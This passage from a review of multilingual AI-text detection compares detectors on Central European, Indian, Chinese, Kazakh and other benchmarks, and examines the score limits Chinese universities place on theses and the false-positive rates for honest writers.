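Macko and Kopal fine-tuned four multilingual models on texts from these collections. The best, based on Llama 3.2, had an AUROC of 0.976 across the seven languages. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.790 with mGPT, a multilingual scoring model. Three public detectors did much worse without further training: the BLOOMZ classifier scored 0.674, the Chinese ChatGPT Detector 0.649 and Longformer 0.563.

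Unfamiliar languages explain only a small part of this gap. On Croatian, models fine-tuned only on Croatian averaged 0.971, models fine-tuned only on German averaged 0.933, and the best public detector scored 0.669. Neither the German-trained models nor the public detectors were trained on labelled Croatian, but only the German-trained models had been trained on the same generators and kinds of text as those in the test.

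Labelled texts are scarcer still for Indian languages. Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IndicDetect* that even DetectRL-X has no language written in a Brahmic script, such as those used for Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Their benchmark has 28,000 texts in each of these three languages. For each language, they collected 4,000 human texts from news, academic writing, film reviews and creative writing. GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each generated another 4,000 from keywords in the human texts. The remaining 12,000 are machine texts altered to avoid detection, for example with synonyms, typing errors or extra spaces.

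Devalla and colleagues trained and tested each detector on one language at a time, using 500 training and 500 test texts in each setting. The first figure in each table cell is the macro-F1 score when the training and test texts were of the same kinds. The second is the average score on three harder tests, one with unfamiliar genres, one with unfamiliar generators and one with altered texts.

| Detector | Hindi | Telugu | Tamil |
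|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, larger version | 0.960, 0.852 | 0.977, 0.961 | 0.942, 0.926 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.992, 0.653 | 0.984, 0.793 | 0.963, 0.761 |
| Binoculars | 0.733, 0.546 | 0.818, 0.743 | 0.864, 0.774 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.777, 0.649 | 0.824, 0.756 | 0.795, 0.674 |

A few hundred labelled texts were therefore enough for accurate detection in familiar conditions, but they did not make every model reliable elsewhere. The fine-tuned Qwen model had the highest score in familiar conditions in all three languages, but scored only 0.55 to 0.58 on unfamiliar genres.

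XLM-RoBERTa's main weakness was its threshold. On altered Hindi texts, its AUROC was 0.994 but its macro-F1 was 0.613, because the alterations had shifted the scores and the old threshold no longer separated human from machine texts.

### DetectRL-X

Wu and colleagues designed DetectRL-X to give eight languages the same kinds and amounts of text. English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, French, Russian, Portuguese and German each have 18,000 human-written texts from before 2022. The texts come in equal numbers from academic papers, news, fiction, Wikipedia, general web pages and pages written to rank well in search engines.

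The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max to produce a machine version of each human text. They had models summarise the original in one sentence and then write a new text of about the same length from the summary. This gave 144,000 human and 144,000 machine texts.

The other 3.17 million texts are variants of these:

- Qwen-Max polished, expanded and condensed both the human and the machine texts.
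- Other programs paraphrased the machine texts in four ways and added four kinds of character-level noise, such as missing letters and invisible spaces.
- Shortened versions of both kinds have about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens.

Two thirds of the texts are for training and one third for testing. All 3.46 million texts come from 144,000 human originals, so the total makes the benchmark look more varied than it is.

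Wu and colleagues also removed human texts that were extremely unpredictable to a language model, and some that were extremely predictable. This filter removes garbled pages, but it can also remove formulaic human writing, which zero-shot detectors are especially likely to flag by mistake.

The study tested twelve detectors. Two were fine-tuned multilingual classifiers, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa. A third, BiScope, trains a classifier on statistics from a language model's predictions. The other nine were statistical methods, including GECScore, which has a model correct a text's grammar and measures how much the text changes. The likelihood-based methods all used Qwen2.5-7B as the scoring model.

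The table gives macro-F1 for eight of the twelve languages. "All languages" means that the researchers trained the detector, or set its threshold, on all eight together. "One language" means that they did so on one language at a time and averaged the results over the test languages.

| Detector | Two-way, all languages | Two-way, one language | Three-way, all languages | Three-way, one language |
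|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.763 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.691 |
| BiScope | 0.929 | 0.799 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| GECScore | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.566 | 0.533 |
| Binoculars | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| LRR | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.389 | 0.382 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.426 | 0.390 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.321 | 0.306 |

LRR combines log-likelihood with the rank of each token among the model's predictions. Log-rank, which uses the ranks alone, did about as well as log-likelihood, and Lastde++ came last. The scores for the other two methods, ReviseDetect and RepreGuard, include zeros. Macro-F1 is zero only if every label is wrong, so these scores probably cover the machine class alone and are not comparable with the rest.

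Human text refined by a model is the main obstacle for the statistical methods. The average log-likelihood per token was −2.24 for human texts and −1.83 for texts that a model wrote from scratch. For human texts that Qwen-Max had polished, expanded or condensed, it was between −1.83 and −1.86, which makes them indistinguishable from machine-written texts by this measure.

### Chinese and English in DetectRL-X

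Machine-generated text was no easier to detect in English than in the other languages when detectors had training texts in all of them. Four representative detectors averaged a two-way macro-F1 of 0.805 for English and 0.819 for Arabic, Russian and Chinese together. The mDeBERTa classifier scored above 0.99 in every language.

Differences between English and Chinese appear when each detector learns from only one language:

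| Detector | English to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.975 (doubtful) | 0.991 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.973 (doubtful) | 0.990 |
| BiScope | 0.967 | 0.565 | 0.954 | 0.689 |
| GECScore | 0.928 | 0.560 | 0.801 | 0.563 |
| Binoculars | 0.669 | 0.605 | 0.724 | 0.573 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.649 | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.655 |

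The two doubtful figures are probably copying errors. Each equals that detector's average across all test languages, and these detectors score above 0.99 on every other language when trained and tested on that language.

Binoculars did better on Chinese than on English, while log-likelihood and GECScore did worse. Log-likelihood did worse because the average scores of human and machine texts were closer in Chinese (0.21 apart, compared with 0.37 in English, in Wu and colleagues' results) and scores varied more from text to text.

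If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the threshold that works best for English would catch 71% of the English machine texts and wrongly flag 34% of the English human ones. On Chinese, it would catch 55% and wrongly flag 39%. Choosing a new threshold for Chinese would help little, because human and machine scores overlap more in Chinese than in English. The same figures imply an AUROC of about 0.75 in English and 0.62 in Chinese.

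Wu and colleagues attribute the greater spread in Chinese to its non-alphabetic writing system, but they did not test this explanation. A weak scoring model is an unlikely cause, since Qwen comes from a Chinese company and handles Chinese well. Differences between the English and Chinese human texts could also contribute.

Some of the difficulties that statistical methods have in Chinese appear only under certain conditions. On texts that Qwen-Max had revised, Binoculars scored about 0.60 in Chinese and Arabic and about 0.75 in English and German. On short texts, detectors scored 0.45 to 0.55 in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and 0.55 to 0.65 in the other languages. The gap narrowed as texts got longer.

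### Detecting text in an unseen language

The fine-tuned classifiers transferred well across languages in two-way classification. Whichever language mDeBERTa was trained on, it scored at least 0.934 on each of the other seven.

This result may overstate how well detectors work in practice. The texts in all eight languages share the same genres, generators and prompts, so a classifier can learn traces of how Wu and colleagues made them as well as general features of machine writing. If a school checked Chinese essays written by a newer chatbot, both the generator and the prompts would be different.

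Thresholds transferred less reliably. mDeBERTa scored 0.934 on Spanish with a threshold chosen for overall accuracy on Russian, but 0.591 with one meant to flag 1% of human texts in Russian. English-trained mDeBERTa scored almost the same on Chinese with both kinds of threshold (0.971 and 0.969), so thresholds that transfer well between one pair of languages may not transfer well between another.

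Transfer between languages was much harder on the three-way task. For each language listed, the next table gives three macro-F1 scores for mDeBERTa: its score when trained and tested on that language, its average on the other seven languages after training on that one, and its average on that language after training on each of the other seven.

| Language | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on others | Trained on others, tested on it |
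|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.979 | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| Chinese | 0.933 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Spanish | 0.955 | 0.821 | 0.678 |
| Arabic | 0.952 | 0.597 | 0.836 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.817 | 0.735 |
| Russian | 0.923 | 0.723 | 0.701 |
| Portuguese | 0.961 | 0.838 | 0.744 |
| German | 0.935 | 0.752 | 0.724 |

Detectors trained on Chinese transferred worst to other languages. Chinese was also the hardest language for detectors trained on other languages, though only slightly harder than Spanish. Arabic was a poor training language but the easiest test language, and distance from English can't explain both results. The best substitute for Chinese training data was Russian, which scored 0.758 on Chinese text, ahead of German at 0.720 and English at 0.686. All three were well below the 0.933 from training on Chinese.

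When trained on one language and tested on another, mDeBERTa averaged 0.736 across all language pairs. The published average of 0.763 is higher because it also includes tests on the training language.

### Training on related languages

Macko and Kopal found that when a language has no labelled texts, training a detector on its closest relative is not always the best choice. They fine-tuned each of their four models on every combination of five languages, always using 3,944 training texts in total, so combinations had no more training data than single languages. They used Slovak and Slovenian only for testing.

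| Training language | Tested on Croatian | Tested on German | Tested on Slovak | Tested on Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.859 |
| Czech | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| German | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| Hungarian | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Polish | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| All five | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.941 |

Croatian was the worst training language for detecting machine-generated text in Slovenian, although the two are neighbouring South Slavic languages. Even Hungarian, which belongs to a different language family, gave better results. For Slovak, training on closely related Czech was no better than training on German.

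The reason is unclear. The Croatian texts may have differed from the Slovenian ones in subject or source, and the four models' results on Slovenian varied most after training on Croatian. About two thirds of the differences between training combinations were not statistically significant.

Training on a mix of languages was safer than training on one. Using all five gave the best overall average, 0.967, compared with 0.954 for Polish or Czech alone and 0.933 for Croatian alone. German and Polish together reached 0.966, so two well-chosen languages worked nearly as well as five.

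### Translating texts into English

Macko and Kopal review three earlier studies that advise against translating texts into English to use the larger number of English detectors. In one, researchers translated human texts from seven languages, including Czech, German and Swedish, and ran public detectors on the English versions. The detectors wrongly flagged these texts more often than human texts originally written in English. In the other two, a multilingual detector did better on Czech and Slovak texts than on their English translations.

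When a text is translated into English before it is checked, a translation program chooses the English words, so a detector that looks for machine-like wording may pick up the program's wording instead of the writer's. A student whose teacher checks work this way could be accused over sentences they did not write.

Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, use translation differently. Their method, TRIDENT, never asks whether the English version looks machine-written:

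1. A language model translates a Hindi text into English and then back into Hindi.
2. A second model turns the original and the returned text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.875, the program labels the original machine-generated.

The idea is that a model tends to reproduce wording it would have chosen anyway, so machine text should change less than human text. Two passages in the paper say the opposite, but its plots and decision rule match this reasoning.

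Agrahari and colleagues tested TRIDENT on SHAKTI, their collection of about a million Hindi texts. SHAKTI contains 83,900 human texts from news, Wikipedia, questions and answers, and student essays, along with 503,400 machine texts and 419,500 altered ones. Averaged over the four genres, TRIDENT with a fixed threshold had a macro-F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.76 for a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa. A version of TRIDENT with an adaptive threshold and another with seven measures of change did no better overall.

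Differences in text length undermine this comparison. Human texts in SHAKTI average 171 characters, while the eight generators' averages range from 693 to 4,573. A rule that flagged every text longer than a few hundred characters might also have done well. Length could affect TRIDENT directly, because one changed word alters the meaning of a 29-word text more than that of a 700-word text.

TRIDENT's macro-F1 of 0.885 on a separate collection of Hindi news is better evidence, because the human texts come from other sources. Agrahari and colleagues also tried the method on seven other languages, using GPT-3.5 as the translator. The method's accuracy was 0.90 on Urdu, 0.89 on Korean, 0.87 on Chinese and 0.77 on Russian. The Urdu test had only 200 texts, so the true accuracy on Urdu could plausibly be from about 0.85 to 0.94.

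The method still needs labelled texts in each language. The best threshold was 0.831 for Chinese, 0.758 for Urdu and 0.689 for Russian. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Gemma 3 as the translator lowered accuracy on Arabic from 0.91 to 0.77. Misspellings in Hindi machine-generated texts reduced accuracy to 0.52.

No study here compares all the training options on the same texts. Training in the target language gave the best results in DetectRL-X, and training on a mixture of languages worked about as well in CEAID. IndicDetect tested only training in the target language. A detector trained on Ammar and colleagues' Urdu dataset might not recognise machine text written from scratch, because all the machine texts in that dataset are paraphrases.

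### Weak scoring models and unusual generators

Hans and colleagues found with Binoculars that a zero-shot detector can miss many machine-generated texts in a language its scoring model handles poorly. If the model was trained on little Tamil, it may give ordinary Tamil sentences probabilities as low as those of unusual ones, so the scores of human and machine text differ less.

The results for Indian languages show that zero-shot detection isn't always better in languages with more resources. Hindi is the largest of the three languages, but Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.618 on it, compared with 0.835 on Telugu and 0.841 on Tamil. LRR did best on Hindi, with 0.777, compared with 0.551 on Telugu and 0.471 on Tamil. The human-written texts come from different sources across the languages, so these differences may be due more to the texts than to the scoring models.

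Detection performance also varies with the model that generated the text. In CEAID, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.967 on texts by Llama 2 but 0.631 on texts by Mistral. Macko and Kopal suggest that Mistral may write poorly in Central European languages, which would make its output less predictable. Some of the difference comes from genre, because the Llama 2 texts were all news. The fine-tuned Llama 3.2 detector was hardly affected, with an AUROC of 0.969 on Mistral's texts.

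Models can also be unusually repetitive in some languages. When Devalla and colleagues used fixed prompts, nearly all the generated Telugu academic texts began with almost the same introduction. The researchers then varied the prompts so that a detector couldn't score well just by recognising that opening. Agrahari and colleagues excluded generator settings that often produced malformed Hindi or switched languages. These choices make a benchmark fairer, but they also remove flaws that detectors could use to identify real machine-generated text in a poorly supported language.

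### Human texts that may be translations

When software translates an English web page into Hindi, it chooses the Hindi words, even though a person wrote the original. If a dataset labels the translation "human", a supervised detector trained on it learns to classify machine-chosen wording as human. If the translation is in a test set with the same label, flagging it counts as a false positive.

Using only text from before ChatGPT does not exclude machine translations, because people used translation software long before then. Wu and colleagues took fiction and general web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered them by language, length and predictability. None of these filters reliably identifies a translation. The number of translated pages that remain is unknown, and their share could differ between languages.

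Removing known translations can leave very little original text. For SHAKTI's essays, Agrahari and colleagues used 126 essays that students had written in Hindi and left out a larger set translated from English. All 126 are about travel, so they can't represent Hindi student writing in general.

Some of the Hindi and Telugu texts labeled as human in IndicDetect could be machine-generated. Devalla and colleagues limited the Tamil human texts to those from before 2022 but describe no such limit for Hindi or Telugu, whose sources include current news and film reviews.

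### Text-analysis tools made for English

A detector that uses grammar or spelling, such as Kim and Lee's for Korean, needs software to analyse them. If a language has no such software, a developer would have to build it first or leave those features out of the detector.

Tools built for English can produce meaningless numbers in other languages. SHAKTI's human-written texts average 171 characters, of which 139 were counted as "special characters", apparently because the tool treated most Hindi letters as symbols. It also counted an average of 1.02 syllables per word in Mistral's Hindi text, which is hardly possible in a language with so many words of more than one syllable.

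Wu and colleagues applied an English readability formula to all eight of their languages:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The readability formula's constants come from work on English. Arabic and Russian texts scored as surprisingly easy to read, and German texts as difficult. These scores can't show which language is easier, because words differ in length and structure across languages, and a syllable counter may work poorly outside English. The scores did not affect the detectors in the leaderboard, but a detector that used such a formula would have the same problem.

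Even the prompts can reflect assumptions from English. The prompt for polishing texts in DetectRL-X includes an instruction not to change words in capitals. The Chinese version keeps this instruction, although Chinese characters have no capitals.

### Commercial priorities

Turnitin's detector supports Dutch but not Chinese or Hindi, which have far more speakers. Of the seven languages in CEAID, it supports only German.

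For each language it supports, a company needs labelled texts, tests of the false positive rate and staff who can investigate complaints. These cost about as much for a language with few paying universities as for one with many, so companies have less financial reason to support languages with few customers. Turnitin's choice of languages fits this explanation, but caution about false accusations or a lack of good data could also explain it.

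Commercial interests also influence public benchmarks. Many of the DetectRL-X researchers work at Alibaba, and they chose eight languages common in business. They say they left out regional languages because data was difficult to collect and because the languages they included had practical value. Some of the search-engine pages also came from company material.

### Which surface cues carry over

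Formatting cues carry over most easily between languages. A program can look for blank lines, bullet points or leftover web-page code in any of them. Nearly identical openings also carry over, if a reader has several texts from the same source to compare.

Detection rules based on punctuation need adapting for each language. Hindi sentences usually end with a vertical stroke (।), so a program that looks only for full stops would treat a whole paragraph as one sentence. Comma rules differ too, because the commas that helped to identify machine-written Korean follow verb endings that Chinese doesn't have.

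In Hindi, punctuation seems to be a weak sign of authorship once text length is taken into account. SHAKTI's human texts average 3.5 punctuation marks and its GPT-3.5 texts average 14.9, but both have about two per 100 characters, and the other generators have between 1.7 and 2.2. Su and colleagues' comma counts for Chinese abstracts were misleading in the same way.

Length can distort vocabulary measures too. Distinct words made up 84% of all words in SHAKTI's human texts and 40% to 60% in the much longer machine texts, so most of this difference could come from length. Stock phrases can't be used as signs of machine text in another language without new counts, since a literal translation of an overused Chinese phrase may be rare or ordinary in Hindi.

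Replacing characters with look-alikes can be easier to detect in some languages than in others. In CEAID, replacing letters with similar ones from other alphabets lowered XLM-RoBERTa's AUROC from 0.954 to 0.522 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.800 to 0.082. A simple program could find many of these changes, because a Polish word should not contain a Cyrillic letter. The same check would not work on Chinese text if the substitute were another ordinary Chinese character.

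### One multilingual detector or several

The case for a single detector is strongest where labelled texts are scarce. With the same total number of training texts, Macko and Kopal's five-language models averaged 0.963 on German, compared with 0.970 for models trained only on German. On Czech, the five-language models did better, at 0.982 against 0.976. Sharing one detector reduced performance little, if at all, in each of the five languages, and the shared detector also worked on Slovak and Slovenian. A developer would have only one model to update when new generators appear.

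Separate detectors for each language can use features that a shared one might miss, such as Korean spacing. They also make it harder for a good average to hide poor results in one language. But each detector needs enough texts from different genres and generators. The fine-tuned Qwen model in IndicDetect shows how badly a detector can perform when its training texts aren't varied enough.

Developers could train one classifier on many languages, then use human-written texts to set a separate threshold for each language and publish the false positive rate. This takes less work than building a full detection dataset because it requires no machine-generated texts. It does require several hundred verifiably human-written texts in each language, from the same kinds of writers whose work will be checked.

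## What happens when these detectors judge real writers?

In China, a detector's score can determine whether a student is allowed to defend a thesis. Students have reported high scores on work they wrote themselves, but these reports don't show how often detectors make this mistake. Ozaman's study of Kazakh measured how often several detectors misjudged human passages written before ChatGPT.

### Limits on theses at Chinese universities

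Sixth Tone reported that at least 15 Chinese universities announced within one year that they would check theses for AI-generated text, with limits ranging from under 20% to 40%. Most used a detector from VIP (维普), which was already a common plagiarism checker. Its main competitors are CNKI (知网) and Wanfang (万方). 毕 (2026), in *论文有“AI防线”，更需育人“高线*, describes such checks as a hard requirement for degrees nationwide since 2024, but the rules differ widely. The limits below come from 中国宁波网's November 2026 news report *知网、万方、维普三平台同文实测* and a notice by Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics (兰州财经大学).

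| University | Theses | Limit | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | Undergraduate, 2026 | 20% in arts subjects, 15% in science, engineering and medicine | The college takes it up with the student and supervisor |
| Nanjing Aeronautics and Astronautics | Students graduating in 2026 | 40% | One retest, and a second failure counts as not passing |
| Shandong Jianzhu | Postgraduate, autumn 2026 | 40% | The student must revise and resubmit |
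| Lanzhou Finance and Economics | Postgraduate, from January 2026 | 15% for doctorates, 20% for full-time and 25% for part-time master's degrees | No review or defence until the thesis passes a retest |

Chinese law allows universities to withhold or revoke a degree if someone else wrote the thesis. According to *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思* (王, 2026), universities generally treat AI ghostwriting as the same offence and rely mainly on outside companies' detection results.

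The platforms' percentages don't all measure the same thing. Wanfang gives the share of the text it suspects is AI-generated. VIP gives an overall risk score and warns that this is not the share of AI-generated content. A university that limits AI-generated content to 20% and checks theses with VIP is therefore applying a limit on the share of text to a risk score.

### Three papers on three platforms

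The November report reprints an account of a test by reporters at The Paper, a Shanghai news site. They asked two AI tools to each write a course paper that didn't sound like AI. They also obtained a paper of nearly 10,000 characters, based on fieldwork and interviews, from a student who said she had written it herself.

| Paper | CNKI | Wanfang | VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, about 2,000 characters | 99.9% | 24.7% | 50.0% |
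| Machine-written, about 3,500 characters | 67.6% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| Student's own | 30.1% | 25.2% | 35.9% |

Wanfang gave the student's paper a higher score than either machine-written one, so no limit could have passed her and failed them. CNKI and VIP ranked the three papers correctly, but a 20% limit would have failed her on every platform. A 40% limit would have passed her on all three, but it would also have passed both machine-written papers on Wanfang. CNKI's report marked transcribed quotes from her interviewees as machine-like. Three papers are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a student's result can depend on which company's detector the university uses.

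Scores also change when a company updates its software. CNKI changed its algorithm on 24 October 2026, and a customer service employee told the reporters scores would be higher afterwards. The reporters resubmitted the student's paper a month later, and 澎湃新闻's *知网等平台AI检测被曝算法存疑近一周系统仍未调整* (2026) gives the same three scores as before. By 25 November, none of the companies had substantively answered questions about their standards, false flags and appeals.

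### Students' accounts

*毕业论文“AI率”该由谁来当裁判* (何 and 相, 2026) describes a Beijing postgraduate whose paper scored 4% in November 2026 and 41% in December, after he had changed less than 5% of the text. He said he had since paid more than 200 yuan for seven checks and reduced the score to 23%. Among other changes, he deleted 首先 ("first") and 其次 ("second"), words that volunteers had associated with ChatGPT in 2023. Careful human writers also use these words, and removing them to lower a score may make an argument harder to follow.

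In *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, Hu and Zhang (2026) describe a postgraduate who spent 780 yuan (about $110) on revisions and retests after a detector flagged descriptions of the student's own experiments. They also submitted an article written entirely by DeepSeek to several detectors, and one scored it at 0%. 虎嗅网's *这届毕业生，忙着让论文与AI划清界限* (2026) reports that a student's own thesis at Huazhong University of Science and Technology scored 36% against a limit of 20%, while at least five classmates who had used AI tools scored close to zero.

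These accounts can't establish how common false flags are, because they come from people with a complaint, and a student accused of using AI has a reason to deny it. Famous older texts don't raise this doubt about authorship. 海峡都市报 (2025) repeats earlier reports that detectors gave high AI scores to 荷塘月色 ("Moonlight over the Lotus Pond"), an essay from 1927, and to Liu Cixin's story 流浪地球 ("The Wandering Earth"). However, both texts probably appear many times in language models' training data, which would make them unusually predictable. A detector that relies on predictability could misjudge them and still do better on a new thesis.

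Students also can't tell from a developer's overall accuracy figure how often a detector flags human writing. The team behind PaperMate, a detector from Nankai University, told China Daily that detectors trained with its method stayed above 85% accuracy on a benchmark where existing ones fell from 90% to about 60%. These are the developers' own figures, and the machine half of their benchmark consists of human texts that models had refined.

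### Changes of policy in 2026

Official policy has moved towards disclosure. A national guide for postgraduate theses, *规范研究生学位论文与实践成果中人工智能工具使用指南*, came out in China in May 2026. It sets no percentage limit and doesn't mention detectors. Students may use AI to find information, organise material, process data and improve their wording, but the central argument and original contribution must be their own. They must declare which tools they used and for what, and examiners should normally question them about it at the defence.

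The guide leaves detailed rules to universities, and some still set percentage limits. Shandong Jianzhu University announced its 40% limit in September, four months after the guide. Other universities use detection less strictly. Beijing Normal University (北京师范大学, 2026) checks every undergraduate thesis, but its notice describes the results as a reference and not a basis for judging originality, according to 何 and 相. At Beijing Information Science and Technology University, supervisors compare a flagged thesis with the student's original plan, progress reports, experiment records and revision history. 厦门大学嘉庚学院 (2025), a college in Fujian, calls a single rigid rule for all subjects unscientific and unworkable.

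Universities can't tell from any of these policies how many honest students their detectors flag. A company could find out by running its detector on theses finished before ChatGPT existed and counting how many exceed each limit. CNKI already has such theses in its large archive. Ozaman has done a similar test on Kazakh passages from the web.

### Five public detectors on Kazakh

Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages, nearly all of them 120 to 320 words long, from Kazakh Wikipedia, 27 news outlets, general web pages, and student reports and essays on 68 educational websites. Nine generators produced another 5,597 passages. Of these, 3,363 are machine-written. The other 2,234 are harder to classify and include human openings that a model continued, human texts that a model polished, machine translations from Russian, and machine texts that another model rewrote to seem human.

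The main tests used 1,530 of the human passages, on topics that Ozaman kept out of training. Five English-trained detectors, publicly available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, classified these passages at their standard threshold. In the table, AUROC covers machine texts by four of the eight generators, and the last column covers all eight.

| Detector | AUROC | Human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | Machine passages caught |
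|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 0.292 | 81.4% | 70.4% | 55% |
| Desklib | 0.537 | 59.3% | 79.6% | 68% |
| Fakespot | 0.621 | 25.5% | 33.3% | 36% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 0.650 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 19% |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.499 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TMR flagged a larger share of the human passages than of the machine ones. The HC3 detector, trained on early ChatGPT answers, labelled every passage human, including the machine-written ones.

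A badly placed threshold can cause a high false positive rate, so Ozaman reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of Kazakh human passages. None of the five detectors then caught more than 1.3% of the machine texts. Four of them flagged 1.6% to 2.5% of the human test passages, so they were more likely to flag human text than machine text. Moving the threshold can't help when human passages are among those with the highest scores.

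Antiplagiat, whose detector Kazakh universities use, advertises a false-positive rate "reduced to 1%" for Kazakh. Ozaman did not test Antiplagiat's detector or any other commercial one.

### How many flags fall on honest writers

As in the earlier example of 1,000 student essays, the share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how many submissions are machine-written:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − m) × F / [(1 − m) × F + m × T]

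Here m is the share of submissions that are machine-written, F is the false positive rate, and T is the share of machine texts that the detector catches. Ozaman assumes that m is 5%, so out of 1,000 submissions, people wrote 950 and machines wrote 50. Fakespot would flag 242 of the human submissions and 18 of the machine ones, so 93% of the 260 submissions it flagged would be the work of honest writers.

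The same calculation shows how calibration can help a detector that ranks texts well. Ozaman fine-tuned the multilingual model mDeBERTa on Kazakh texts and tested it at its default threshold and at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human writing.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, of 950 | Machine texts caught, of 50 | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 773 | 28 | 97% |
| Fakespot | 242 | 18 | 93% |
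| mDeBERTa, default threshold | 72 | 49 | 59% |
| mDeBERTa, calibrated | 8 | 47 | 14% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.998, mDeBERTa at its default threshold would flag more human-written texts than machine-generated ones. Calibration would remove about nine in ten of these false flags, but the detector would then miss two of the 49 machine-generated texts it had correctly flagged.

These results are less certain than the table suggests. The calibrated detector flagged 0.8% of the human test passages, but Ozaman's 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 3.7%, mainly because only 391 passages determined the threshold. At 3.7%, it would flag 35 of the 950 human texts. If it still caught 47 machine texts, 43% of its flags would be wrong.

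The 5% is also an assumption, since no one knows what share of a given class's submissions is machine-written. If half were, 42% of Fakespot's flags would be wrong instead of 93%.

### Short texts

mDeBERTa flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages at its default threshold, but 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. Another fine-tuned model, XLM-RoBERTa, went from 9.9% to 21.1%, and Fakespot from 25.5% to 87.6%. Short answers and forum posts by honest writers would therefore be at much greater risk than long essays.

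mDeBERTa's errors come partly from its training texts. The generators usually wrote less than the prompts asked for, and 18.5% of the machine texts were under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. A classifier trained on these texts can learn to label short texts as machine-written.

Adding texts from Sherkala and KazLLM, two models built for Kazakh, to the training data made false positives on short human texts much more common. The retrained mDeBERTa flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts at its default threshold. The new training data covered more generators, but nearly two thirds of Sherkala's texts were under 120 words, which strengthened the false association between short length and machine authorship.

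A threshold calibrated on full-length texts lowered the original mDeBERTa's false positive rate on 50-word excerpts to 1.0%, but it also reduced the share of 50-word machine texts the model caught from 99.5% to 67.5%.

### Latin script

Kazakhstan writes Kazakh in the Cyrillic alphabet but is officially moving to a Latin one. Ozaman automatically converted human and machine passages into the 2021 version of the Latin alphabet. The words stayed the same, but mDeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.384, worse than guessing, and it caught none of the machine texts at its calibrated threshold. Of the 20 detectors tested, 17 caught at most 0.5% of the converted machine texts. The other three caught more, but also flagged between 15% and 85% of the converted human texts.

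Converting the text back to Cyrillic before scoring it fixes this. mDeBERTa then caught 99.0% of the same machine-generated texts without retraining. This is an easy case because a program had produced the Latin spellings, and a second program restored 96.1% of the words exactly. People who type Kazakh in Latin letters often use informal spellings, which the study didn't cover.

Mixed alphabets are a related problem. The Cyrillic and Latin letters "i" look identical but have different character codes. Replacing 10% of the eligible Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes reduced the share of machine texts that mDeBERTa caught from 99.0% to 63.3%, and changing them back restored it. Look-alikes also occur in ordinary human typing. They appeared in 5.2% of the human passages, compared with 1.7% of the machine ones, so a school can't treat them as proof that someone was trying to fool the detector.

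### The choice of scoring model

Binoculars needs no labelled Kazakh texts, but its results depended heavily on which pair of models it used to measure predictability. The table shows the AUROC of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with four model families, and how many machine texts each combination caught at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human passages.

| Scoring models | Binoculars, AUROC | Binoculars, caught | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT, caught |
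|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.931 | 50.3% | 0.761 | 10.8% |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.731 | 0.9% | 0.808 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 | 3.6% | 0.814 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.509 | 1.3% | 0.475 | 1.5% |

Binoculars with a pair of Qwen models was almost perfect on unaltered Chinese stories in the 2025 shared task. On Kazakh, with a smaller and newer pair of Qwen models, it did no better than guessing. A university can't assume that a zero-shot detector that works on one language will work on its students' language.

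Each row of the table changes both the model and the tokeniser, but one comparison in the study keeps the tokeniser and design the same. When Ozaman replaced mGPT with a version trained further on Kazakh, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.849. Better knowledge of the language helped, but much less than switching to Gemma helped Binoculars.

The AUROC of 0.931 with Gemma may be somewhat too high, because two of the four generators were Gemini models and Google builds Gemma from the same technology as Gemini. Even so, the detector missed half of the machine texts. Binoculars with mGPT, which had an AUROC of 0.731, caught fewer than one in 100.

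After calibration, the zero-shot detectors in the table wrongly flagged only 0.7% to 1.4% of new human passages. A school using one would rarely accuse an honest student, but it would miss most machine-written work.

### What simple statistics revealed

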